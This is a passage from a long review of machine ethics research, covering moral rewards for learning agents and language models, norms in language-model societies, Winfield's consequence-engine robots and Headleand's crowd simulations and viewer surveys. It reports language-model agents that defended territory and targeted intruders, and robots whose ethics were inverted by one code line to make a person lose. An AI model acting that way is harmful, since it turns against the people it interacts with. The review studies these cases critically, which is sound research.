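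Information about a partner's need made help better targeted, but only once the agent had a reason to help. The same pattern appeared when the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five cells and carry it to the other, and when two agents moved freely over a field. In the field, an agent whose energy fell too low could not move, and coupled agents learned to bring it food.

The uncoupled agents' failure in the simplest test is unsurprising. As Yoshida and Man show before any learning takes place, eating is always the possessor's best action if only its own energy counts, and the partner has no way to return the help. The result therefore doesn't show that helping always requires coupling, since reciprocity can give a selfish agent a reason to help if the other can help it later. The field tests this more fairly because either agent might later need rescuing, and the uncoupled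 agents still did not learn to share. But sudden injuries happened to each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, so the agents had few chances to learn that a living partner was valuable.

In a later paper, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave the agents no direct access to a partner's energy. Instead, each agent had an outward "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network computed from its energy. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner's. On the row of cells, trials lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor could only observe, and between 2,100 and 2,800 when the inferred need also counted towards its drive. The method relies on both agents having the same link between energy and expression. Yet coupling lengthened the trials even when the possessor had not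 learned to read expressions and its estimates came from a random network. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the simplest test. They suggest this may be because energy on the row of cells varied continuously instead of being only high or low, but say more experiments are needed to understand it.

The Vessels' empathy sensor is also a coupling, but it connects directly to the motors. Headleand decided that others' distress should affect a Vessel and that the Vessel should respond by driving faster. This is why an Altruism Vessel leaves the lamp even if it is blocking nobody. Yoshida and Man decided only that a partner's distress should affect an agent, and by how much. Their agents learned to fetch food, carry it and hand it over. To do so, they needed more machinery, including a network with memory, so they were not reactive agents.

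### Rewards that express a moral theory

Other researchers design the reward to match an ethical theory. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi had pairs of learners play three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some rewards depended on consequences and others on norms or virtues. The researchers present this as a bottom-up alternative to programming ethical constraints, though they specified the moral content of the rewards themselves.

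The choice of reward can remove a learner's dilemma before learning begins. In one version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. If a utilitarian learner's reward is the sum of both players' points, it is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 2 to the learner's reward whatever the other player does. A reward based on a norm could instead subtract points for defecting against someone who has just cooperated, regardless of the total.

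The designer does not specify what happens when different learners meet. A utilitarian learner with this reward should keep cooperating with a selfish one that exploits it, because a total of 4 is better than 2. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that, in mixed populations, certain types of moral learner steered selfish ones towards more cooperation. This is more interesting than the moral learners' own cooperation, since nobody rewarded the selfish learners for cooperating.

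The method also works on large language models. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained such models further with moral rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that had developed a selfish strategy could unlearn it, and some moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

Such training can push a model towards rival ethical theories. *MoralReason* (2025) describes rewarding a model for reasoning in line with one ethical framework and then giving it unfamiliar dilemmas. Training on deontology raised the model's score for deontological answers from about 0.21 to 0.66, and training on utilitarianism moved it towards utilitarian answers. Virtue ethics was harder to teach. The model learned to apply a framework to new cases without the reward spelling out how, but the researchers chose the framework.

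### Societies of language models

Researchers have also had many language models interact to see whether norms develop. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. Each copy wrote its own strategy as a single sentence. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined among copies of GPT-4o, and often collapsed among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models date from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Results also differed between runs with the same model, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to small differences at the start.

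*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that the results of such games largely follow from the payoffs the experimenter sets. But the three models behaved differently when playing for the same payoffs, so their training must account for some of the difference. More persuasively, the paper concludes that the experiments show language models can sustain norms, but don't show what the models would treat as important if nobody had set the payoffs.

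Behaviour also depends on circumstances. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put models in games where the profitable choice conflicted with a duty, such as protecting customers' privacy. Every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a game about contributing to a shared fund. This may be partly because players can contribute a little to a fund, but can only cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

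*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a less scripted world, in which language-model agents need resources to survive and can leave written artifacts for others to use. When resources were plentiful, agents defended territory and repeatedly targeted those who entered it. Scarcity and shared artifacts favoured stable cooperation. Agents that could not build on artifacts still passed on norms in conversation, but the norms did not seem to last. The designers supplied the resources and artifacts but did not tell the agents to defend territory.

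Sometimes the designers supply much more. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Evolutionary Agent, whose designers chose both the initial norms and the direction in which they should evolve. It also covers work by Horiguchi and colleagues, who set how vengeful and how bold each agent was. The agents then developed "metanorms" through conversation, punishing those who failed to punish rule-breakers. Axelrod, who ran the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, had described metanorms in 1986, so the idea could have been in the models' training text.

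### Why the training text matters

This possibility is central to a dispute about a much simpler norm. In the "naming game", two random members of a population each choose a word from their own list and get a reward if the words match. After a match, both players drop all their other words. Populations of very simple programs can settle on one shared word this way without central coordination. Ashery and colleagues had language models play a version of the game and reported that conventions emerged spontaneously.

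Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known outcome. The behaviour would look the same either way. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team respond that the populations also developed collective biases, and that a committed minority could overturn a convention once it reached a critical size. They argue that both results come from the dynamics of the group. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that something happened at the population level, although human writing still influenced each member's choices.

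Their training makes language models poorly suited to testing whether morality can arise from simple parts. The training text is full of promises, apologies, arguments about fairness and explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and developers usually train the models further to be helpful. When such a model shares or punishes, it may be applying norms that people had already worked out. The models are also not simple, since they have billions of adjustable connections, compared with 33 in Waibel and colleagues' robots. Societies of language models are better suited to studying how existing norms spread, compete and break down.

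Disguising a game so that a model cannot recognise it would help rule out recall of a known result, but the model would still have learned about fairness from the rest of its training data. A stricter test would need a model trained without any moral language, which seems hard to remove from human writing without also removing most of what people say about one another. The evolved robots avoid this problem because their first genomes were random numbers.

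## Predicting consequences before acting

Selection gave the food-sharing robots useful responses to their sensors, but the robots did not predict what sharing would lead to. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) programmed a small wheeled robot called an e-puck to simulate several actions and compare the results before choosing one. They called the added part a consequence engine. It runs alongside simpler controls, including an obstacle-avoidance reflex modelled on Braitenberg's vehicles.

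### How the consequence engine works

Suppose a robot sees a person walking towards a hole in the ground. The engine then goes through these steps.

1. It takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. It picks one action the robot could take and simulates the result, assuming that the person keeps walking straight ahead.
3. It scores the danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A slow collision scores 4.
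4. It repeats this for every other action.
5. A rule compares the scores and passes the preferred action to the robot's controls.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with four actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide |
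| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the action safest for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision.

The rule puts no limit on what the robot may lose. The robot would accept a danger of 10 to itself to reduce the person's danger from 10 to 9. But if no action could help the person, all the scores for the person would be the same and the robot would look after itself, whereas the Altruism Vessel doesn't check whether it can help.

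The real robot considered about 30 actions every half second, each a move to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. Its simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so it could run a 10-second simulation of each action in that half second. The engine scored the points by adding a pull towards the goal and, when someone was in danger, a stronger pull towards them. An e-puck is too small to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and overhead cameras tracked the robots.

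The engine keeps no memory from one half second to the next, so the same positions and headings would lead to the same choice. This robot differs from a reactive agent because it uses a model of the world to compare possible futures.

### One robot in danger, then two

Other e-pucks stood in for people. They could not detect the hole, which was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. When the ethical robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one other robot headed for the hole, the ethical robot always left its route, intercepted the other robot and then carried on to its goal.

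The ethical robot came close enough to set off the other robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned that robot away from the hole. The rescue therefore depended on a simple reflex in the robot being rescued. A person might step around the ethical robot and keep walking toward the hole.

In the third trial, two robots started at equal distances from the hole and headed towards it. The ethical robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent. It therefore saved only a third of the robots in danger (22 of 66).

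Headleand correctly reports that the ethical robot succeeded in 58 per cent of runs, but attributes the successes to noise in its internal simulation. Winfield and colleagues attribute them to small differences in where and when the real robots started. Because of these differences, the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first, and the ethical robot went to that one. If it had time left, it could save the other too. Headleand writes that the robot "only" succeeded this often, whereas Winfield and colleagues were surprised that the rate was so high.

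The failures came from indecision. In one illustrated run, the ethical robot detected the danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds, but by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the robot "dithers" because it can change its decision every half second. It had time to do so about ten times between those two points.

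Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two robots, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not just be convenient for engineers. That is a good reason not to favour one kind of person over another, but a weaker reason not to choose at random, which would favour nobody. The ethical robot always managed to rescue a single robot, so if it had picked one of the two and stuck to its choice, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. It would have needed a little memory to do this, because a robot that chose at random again every half second would keep switching between the two.

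### The Ethical Layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, developed the idea with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a human. The other had an "Ethical Layer", a separate part that checks the actions the robot's ordinary controls propose and can override those controls. The ethical standard was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot, in order of priority, to protect humans, obey them and protect itself.

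The robots walked between two tables, one of which the experimenters designated dangerous. The ethical robot used the direction the "human" faced to infer which table it was heading for. The ethical robot then considered going to either table or to one of three points on the human's path, leaving out any point it could not reach before the human. It assumed that both robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

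The layer calculated each robot's safety from its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. Each action then received a score.

- If the human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, that number was the score.
- Otherwise, the score was the robot's own safety, plus 0.75 if the action followed an order or minus 0.75 if it broke one.

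A human more than about 36 centimetres from the dangerous table therefore counted as safe. If a human at a safe distance orders the robot to go to that table, obeying scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 and going to the safe table scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the robot obeys.

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the same code.

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous table | went to the safe table |
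| The human ordered it to the dangerous table | obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous table | blocked the way, at some risk to itself, then went to its own goal |
| The human did the same after ordering the robot to the other table | blocked the way first, then obeyed |

The experiments show that one scoring rule can produce all three of Asimov's priorities in the right order. Vanderelst and Winfield give no success rates, however, so the experiments do not show how reliable the robot would be. The task was also easy in one respect, because the robot could walk more than twice as fast as the human. BCS's *Ethical robotics*, a report of a talk by Winfield, describes a rerun of the hole experiment with humanoid robots in which the ethical robot saved the other robot only about half the time.

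The later design partly addresses dithering, because the layer imposes an action only if it beats the next best by a set margin. But as described, if two rescues were equally good, the layer would impose neither. The four experiments did not test this, because none of them involved two humans in danger.

### Making the robot competitive or aggressive

Vanderelst and Winfield write that the scoring step determines which ethical rules the robot follows. They demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) by changing one line of the scoring code.

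The two NAO robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. The experimenters gave the ethical robot the answer, but the robot standing in for a human had to guess. The ethical robot could do nothing, go to either button or point at either button. It predicted the result of each action, assuming the player would go wherever it pointed.

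| Version | If the player headed for the right button | If the player headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | did nothing | pointed to the right one, and the player switched |
| Competitive | went to the right button itself and blocked the player | went to the right button itself and let the player lose |
| Aggressive | pointed to the wrong one, and the player switched | did nothing |

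The ethical version scored actions by how well they turned out for the player. The aggressive version used the negative of that score. It gained nothing from the player's loss and never went to the right button itself.

All three versions had the same ability to predict, so what made the first one helpful was its designers' choice of whose reward to count and whether to count it as good or bad. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) supports the same conclusion. It describes work on formally checking the e-puck's choices. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this was done by replacing the robot's numerical scores with logical comparisons of how serious each outcome was and who suffered it. Such a check can confirm that a robot follows its rule, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is good.

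A Vessel is just as easy to reverse. If red light slowed its motors and blue light sped them up, it would settle among neighbours in distress. But it could only stay or leave, whereas the aggressive NAO chose the action that would make the player lose. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the better a robot understands people, the more harm someone could do by misusing it.

They describe three ways this could happen. A manufacturer might hide unethical behaviour in a product, a user might change its ethical settings, or a hacker might rewrite its rules. Encryption and checks against a secure server would help, but they doubt these would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risks raise serious doubts about building ethical decisions into machines such as driverless cars. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield says that two years earlier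 he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The argument about hacking seems weaker than the demonstration, because someone who could rewrite a car's ethical rules could probably also interfere with its steering. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that ordinary robots are vulnerable too, but think they would be harder to turn into weapons. This is plausible if the ethical robot already contains a model of how people move and what harms them, which an attacker would otherwise have to build.

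### An "ethical zombie"

In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie" because its good behaviour comes from its programming, not its own choice. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he explained that the robot must follow the harm-reducing rules its designers wrote and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

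The same article quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the e-puck could be called ethical in a limited sense. She noted that its designers had assumed a consequentialist approach. She argued that any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences, though many philosophers reject the view that only consequences matter. The designers could therefore say that their robot takes into account "one kind of moral consideration", without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered.

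This seems a fair description of what the robot does. It takes account of physical danger over the next 10 seconds but not of promises, consent or fairness. The humanoid version adds obedience, a different kind of consideration, but only as 0.75 points in a score. Whether either robot reasons morally depends on more than what its score includes.

### What prediction has to leave out

A robot that predicts consequences has to ignore most of them, and the frame problem is the difficulty of knowing which ones to ignore. Headleand describes a wider version, in which a theory that judges acts by their consequences needs a way to decide how far ahead to look. The information needed for a long forecast is usually incomplete.

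Before switching on the robot, Winfield and colleagues programmed it with one hole, 30 destinations, a 10-second limit and the assumption that other robots move in straight lines. They acknowledge that it could not respond to changes in its surroundings, because they had programmed its model of the world in advance. If someone had added a second hole without updating the model, the robot could have turned another robot away from the first hole and into the second, and its engine would have scored this as a rescue.

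Headleand argues that reactive designs avoid the frame problem by computing only the next action, which also makes them fast enough to simulate large crowds. Headleand adds that people often act on instinct or experience instead of planning far ahead. Vanderelst and Winfield cite a related study by Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, in which the best-fitting model of human reasoning was one where people weigh no more than two or three strategies at once.

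A Vessel never has to decide which consequences to examine, but its designer has to decide which features of a situation should affect its motors, and that decision can go wrong in much the same way. Headleand wired the Altruism Vessel to respond to nearby distress but not to whether leaving would help, and many of these Vessels died.

A reactive agent also cannot distinguish between two acts that look alike now but end differently. Suppose a Vessel with a low battery is about to drive away from a lamp, and there may or may not be another lamp ahead, just beyond the range of its sensors. Its readings are the same in both cases, so it drives away regardless, and it runs out of power unless there is a second lamp where it can recharge. An agent with a map could simulate the journey first and stay where it was if there was no second lamp.

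Collisions are another example. A Hedonism Vessel backs away from a bump on the front, whatever the consequences. The e-puck can accept a collision that keeps someone out of a hole and avoid one that helps nobody, even if both would produce the same bump sensor reading.

Prediction may not be necessary in situations as simple as those in these experiments. A reactive robot with the right sensors could follow the rule "if the player heads for the wrong button, point to the other one". Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of their paper, that simulation is most useful in situations a robot has not met before, because designers do not have to list every hazard and the correct response to it. A good test would put both kinds of robot in new arrangements of holes and people and give the predictive one an accurate map.

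### Reactive responses below, prediction above

Headleand suggests that future work could combine the two approaches, modelled on two-level utilitarianism, the theory that people should normally follow intuitive moral rules and think critically only when they face a dilemma. A Vessel's wiring would form the lower level and respond immediately to changes in the surroundings. Something like Winfield's engine would form the upper level and take over in dilemmas. Headleand also suggests adding a part that could explain the agent's actions, for example after a road accident.

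The e-puck already has part of this arrangement. Its basic controls, including obstacle avoidance, run ten times a second, and the engine above them runs twice a second. But the engine runs all the time, whereas Headleand's upper level would be needed only in dilemmas. Something would therefore have to recognise a dilemma, which may itself require prediction. In the lamp example, nothing in the Vessel's readings indicates that leaving could be fatal.

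A designer could instead use a rough signal, such as low welfare in both a Vessel and its neighbours, to switch on the upper level. This would catch some conflicts and miss others. Headleand also expects the upper level to do the less urgent reasoning, but dilemmas can be urgent, as when the e-puck with two robots to save had less than five seconds.

### Machine ethics in robots now

In the 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that there probably would not be any for some years. He described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community, unlike the larger field of robot ethics, which concerns how people should design and use robots.

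Winfield also called his own work "bottom-up", but he used that term for rule-based approaches and "top-down" for training. The usual terminology of Allen, Smit and Wallach is the reverse. By their definitions, a robot with a hard-coded rule about harm is mainly a top-down design, even if its movements are partly reactive.

The community has grown a little. Scallan (2026), in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports on a tutorial in Manchester in November 2026 alongside the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. Louise Dennis, who chaired the programme and had worked with Winfield on checking the e-puck, recalled that only about five people attended the first workshop. The tutorial drew economists, engineers, theologians and policy experts.

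Two of the talks addressed the choice the scoring step leaves to designers. Marcus Pivato discussed what to do when it is unclear which moral theory is right. One proposal is to treat the theories as voters. In a Borda count with three possible actions, for example, each theory would give 2 points to the action it ranks first, 1 to the second and none to the third. This avoids relying on a single theory, but someone still has to decide which theories to include.

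Radu Calinescu presented SLEEC, a framework for turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural expectations into precise rules that engineers can check.

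## What human observers see

The descriptions of Vessels as "courteous" or "unconcerned" come from Headleand, their designer. The thesis also includes two surveys of outside observers, who watched crowds of more elaborate characters, not Vessels, escaping from an explosion. The surveys test whether people can recognise ethical theories in those crowds, so they are only indirect evidence about the Vessels.

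### How the crowd characters work

Headleand found the Vessels too robotic to pass for people and suspected that emotion was missing. The crowd characters therefore use a new design, the Trilogy architecture, which has layers for sensing, thinking and acting. The thinking layer has three parts.

- The conative part contains eight basic drives, such as heading for an exit, fleeing danger, staying with the group and approaching a neighbour in need. Each drive proposes a direction, and the character follows a weighted average.
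- The cognitive part contains modules for egoism, altruism and utilitarianism, which strengthen some drives and weaken others.
- The affective part gives the character an emotional state, which changes how much influence each module has.

The egoism module strengthens the drives to reach an exit and flee danger. The altruism module strengthens the drive to approach neighbours in need. When the average welfare of nearby characters is low, it also weakens the drives to reach an exit and flee. The utilitarianism module includes the character's own welfare in the average, and sends the character to help only when that average is low and the character's own welfare is positive.

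The emotional state depends on three levels that Headleand named after brain chemicals. "Serotonin" rises as the character gets closer to the middle of its group, "dopamine" as it gets closer to an exit, and "adrenaline" as it gets closer to danger. Each level is

max(0, 1 − d/v)

where d is the distance and v is how far the character can see, which is 30 units. A character 6 units from the explosion therefore has an adrenaline level of 0.8. The program compares the three levels with fixed values for eight emotions and picks the closest match. At each step, distress adds 0.05 to the weight of the egoism module and takes 0.02 from altruism, while joy takes 0.03 from egoism and adds 0.03 to altruism. These changes accumulate, so characters with emotional states have a kind of memory and are not strictly reactive.

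Much of the helping is also explicitly designed in. A crowd character has a drive that steers it towards neighbours in need, whereas a Hedonism Vessel seems to make way for others even though it has no part for doing so.

### The evacuation scene

The characters start in a square space with obstacles and narrow exits, like a shopping centre. A red circle stands for the explosion. Now and then a character gets hurt at random. It turns red, slows to a fifth of its normal speed and makes a call for help that others within 20 units can hear. It recovers as soon as another character touches it.

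Headleand's thesis lists 19 news videos of crowds in events such as protests and attacks. In this footage, some people ignored others in distress, some set off to help and then turned back, and a few moved towards danger to reach someone. Headleand adjusted the settings by eye over 129 simulations until the simulated crowd behaved as expected, then checked that similar events occurred. Each version gave one ethics module a weight of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each.

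The mainly egoist crowd headed straight for the nearest exits, jammed them and ignored the injured. Characters in the mainly altruist crowd kept further apart, sometimes stood against a wall to let others pass, and went back towards the explosion to help. The mainly utilitarian crowd split into small groups. Its members sometimes set off towards an injured character and then turned away. They also occasionally seemed to queue at an exit, which Headleand explains happened because members of a group reached it at different times.

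### The first survey

In the first survey, 51 people watched six videos online, showing each of the three crowds with and without emotional states. They first read definitions of egoism (acting in one's own interest with no obligation to others), altruism (benefiting others with no gain, or even a loss, to oneself) and utilitarianism (benefiting the community as a whole instead of a particular individual). For each video, viewers ranked the three labels from most to least likely, so someone guessing would put the right label first 33 per cent of the time. They also rated how believable each video was, from 1 to 5.

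| Crowd | Correct first choice, without emotional states | Correct first choice, with them | Average believability, without | Average believability, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 72.5% | 76.5% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Altruism | 66.7% | 56.9% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Utilitarianism | 54.9% | 64.7% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Viewers did much better than chance with every video. Emotional states had no consistent effect on recognition. With them, viewers gave five fewer correct answers for altruism and five more for utilitarianism. But emotional states made all three crowds more believable. One viewer described characters without them as "too purposeful", and another noted that the emotional characters took time to decide.

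Viewers rated the egoists most believable and the altruists least, and one viewer found the altruists unrealistic because they did not protect themselves. These ratings measure believability, not how ethical the characters looked, and probably reflect how viewers expect people to behave after an explosion.

Another viewer labelled the emotional egoists utilitarian, reasoning that leaving the injured behind let everyone else escape more easily. This counts as a mistake in the results, but it is a sensible reading of the video. The same movements can fit two theories, depending on what the viewer thinks would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

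### The second survey

The second survey had 78 viewers and added a control crowd with the emotional states and ethics modules switched off, leaving only the basic drives. Viewers had a fourth label, "unmotivated", which meant that ethical concerns did not motivate the actions. By guessing, about 20 of the 78 viewers (25 per cent) would now choose the right label. The viewers' first choices were as follows.

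| Crowd shown | Chose egoism | Chose altruism | Chose utilitarianism | Chose unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | **48** | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Altruism | 2 | **44** | 28 | 4 |
| Utilitarianism | 4 | 24 | **45** | 5 |
| Unmotivated | 20 | 0 | 10 | **48** |

Between 56 and 62 per cent of viewers chose the right label for each crowd. In most errors, viewers confused egoism with unmotivated, or altruism with utilitarianism. If we treat each of these pairs as one category, viewers chose the right category 91 per cent of the time. When they did, they picked the right label within it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

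Viewers were therefore very good at telling helpful crowds from unhelpful ones, but only moderately good at telling one ethical theory from another. To recognise a helpful crowd, they may only have needed to notice whether characters went to the red ones. The 65 per cent figure may slightly overstate viewers' ability, because each viewer saw one video of each kind and could have worked out some labels by elimination.

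Headleand says viewers confused egoism with unmotivated behaviour partly because some of them did not accept that egoism is an ethical position. One wrote that the character "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical". This explanation seems fair, but it also means the fourth label, "unmotivated", has a problem, because a viewer who thought that simulated characters cannot have ethical concerns could reasonably have chosen it for all four videos.

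Average believability was 3.9 for egoism, 3.1 for altruism, 3.6 for utilitarianism and 1.9 for the control. These averages come from the printed totals because the thesis's table of individual ratings contains an error. For the three ethical crowds, the column for ratings of 5 repeats the column for ratings of 4, so each row adds up to between 91 and 121 ratings, although there were only 78 viewers. If that column read 19, 4 and 4, each row would add up to 78 and match its printed total.

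The control's low score surprised Headleand, because it moved much like Boids, a flocking simulation that people usually find believable. The score may have been low because Headleand tuned the three ethical crowds to look right but made the control by switching parts off. The control also lacked both emotional states and ethics modules, so the survey cannot show which of the two made the other crowds more believable.

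### What matching a label can show

The surveys show that the crowds moved in visibly different ways and that people could match these differences to short definitions. They do not show that viewers would have thought of ethics without the definitions. Similarly, people asked whether a cloud looks more like a rabbit or a teapot would probably agree more often than chance, even though many would have seen neither unprompted.

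Headleand also wrote the definitions and tuned the movement, so the surveys mainly test whether a designer can convey an idea of egoism or altruism through animation. Doing so is worthwhile, and Headleand is open about the aim. The simulations are for films and games, which rely on the audience accepting an illusion, so Headleand treats viewers' impressions as one of the most important things to measure.

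This is a good defence of the surveys as a test of fiction. But Headleand also cites the surveys as the clearest evidence that the characters are artificial ethical agents, and for that claim they are much weaker evidence. An animator could draw the same videos frame by frame, and viewers would presumably give the same answers, even though the drawings would have no ethics modules, drives or sensors.

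### Motives in cardboard shapes

The psychologists Heider and Simmel made a film of this kind for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They moved cardboard cut-outs a short distance at a time and photographed each position. The film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door.

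They asked 34 undergraduate women simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote almost entirely in geometric terms, but at one point she called the large triangle "he".

A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. The first group's answers are better evidence that people see motives without prompting, because the second group was also asked what kind of person each shape was and why the triangles fought.

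Heider and Simmel found that viewers inferred much of a shape's motive from the surrounding events. The disc and the large triangle moved through the rectangle's door in much the same way. When the disc entered during the fight, nearly everyone in the second group thought it was seeking safety. When the large triangle entered just before chasing the disc, viewers in the first group who gave a reason described its entry as pursuit.

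A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

Headleand's scene provides similar context. A character's left turn looks like the start of a rescue if an injured character is lying on that side, whereas in an empty room it is only a change of direction. The Vessels' coloured lights may have the same effect. A Vessel that rolls away from a lamp looks more generous if the Vessel behind it glows red.

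Viewers described the cardboard shapes as brave, timid and cruel, although the shapes had no motives. An observer's moral description is therefore very weak evidence about the mechanism behind the behaviour. People also have to judge one another partly from movement and context, and they are not always wrong about motives.

*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers have kept using the original film. Part of this literature therefore depends on a single story. The study introduced 32 new animations with various social plots.

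### Whether infants prefer helpers

Some psychologists think that people begin to judge helpful and unhelpful characters in their first year. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character that helped another climb a hill to one that hindered it. If this interpretation is right, people make something like moral judgements of simple figures long before they learn words like "altruism".

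*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that an attempt to repeat the result with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories did not find the preference. Several smaller attempts have also failed.

However, Hamlin's group has since found a preference for helpers in a different situation. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, ran three online experiments with 141 infants in total. In the puppet shows, one puppet lost its ball and others either returned it or took it away. Infants looked longer at puppets that always helped than at those that always hindered. But when puppets acted out of character one time in five, infants no longer reliably distinguished the mostly helpful puppets from the mostly unhelpful ones. Woo and colleagues add that analyses combining many studies, including the failures, still find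 an overall preference for helpful characters.

It seems reasonable to doubt the hill result and leave the wider question open. Testing more infants may not settle that question because, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, current methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot overcome.

Even a reliable preference would not show that infants make moral judgements. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* examines whether infants explain help by the helper's character or by its relationship with the one it helps. The title suggests that they infer a relationship. An infant who sees a rescue may conclude that the two are close rather than that the rescuer is good.

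This dispute hardly affects how we should interpret the crowd surveys, because the viewers were adults, and the evidence that adults see motives in moving shapes does not depend on when the habit begins.

### The Moral Turing Test

Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a version in which the conversation is only about morality. If judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent. Headleand explains that this version avoids the need to agree on an ethical standard or define "moral", and that it holds people and machines to the same standard.

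The moral Turing test measures whether a machine resembles people, who are not always good moral judges. A machine could pass by imitating moral conversation, much as early chatbots did fairly well in ordinary Turing tests with very limited methods. Failing also proves little, because people in such tests have sometimes failed to convince judges that they were human. Headleand notes that a machine could fail Turing's original test by being more intelligent than a person. A machine could fail the moral version by being unusually honest.

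The test also requires language. In 2016 Headleand expected this requirement to rule out machines for the foreseeable future. Language models can now discuss morality fluently, although they may be repeating arguments from their training text. A Vessel still could not take part, however considerately it behaved.

Allen and Wendell Wallach preferred a test of actions, in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with clues to their identities removed. This would suit a Vessel better, but whoever wrote the descriptions would have to choose between "gave up its place" and "moved four units to the left". The first already includes the moral judgement that should come from the judge.

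Headleand decided against comparing the crowds with real people, partly because nobody can stage an explosion with live actors. Forcing a judge to choose between two options also loses information. In one study the thesis describes, judges watched recorded games of Pong and said which player was more human. One judge was right 14 times out of 16, and another was wrong 14 times. The second judge could probably tell the players apart but had the wrong idea of what human play looks like. Viewers of the crowds could also have noticed a consistent difference but disagreed about what to call it.

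### A stronger test

Before anyone mentioned ethics, a better study would ask people to write down what happened, as Heider and Simmel did. It should include the Vessels themselves. Other people, who did not know which video each description came from, could then count how often viewers used moral terms and which ones. Headleand's surveys had a comment box, but few people used it, and respondents had already read the definitions.

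The study would also need controls that look similar but contain no response to need. For the crowds, an experimenter could record an altruist crowd and then change which characters turn red and slow down, without changing anyone else's path. The others would still swerve, stop and turn back, but no longer towards the injured. If viewers described this crowd as altruistic just as often, they would be reacting to the general style of movement or to the setting. If they stopped, the link between one character's need and another's movement would matter. Any separate control crowd should get as much tuning as the ethical ones.

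The experimenter could hide the Vessels' coloured lights from some viewers. All viewers would see the same motion, so any difference in their descriptions would come from whether they could see the lights, which show the Vessels' welfare.

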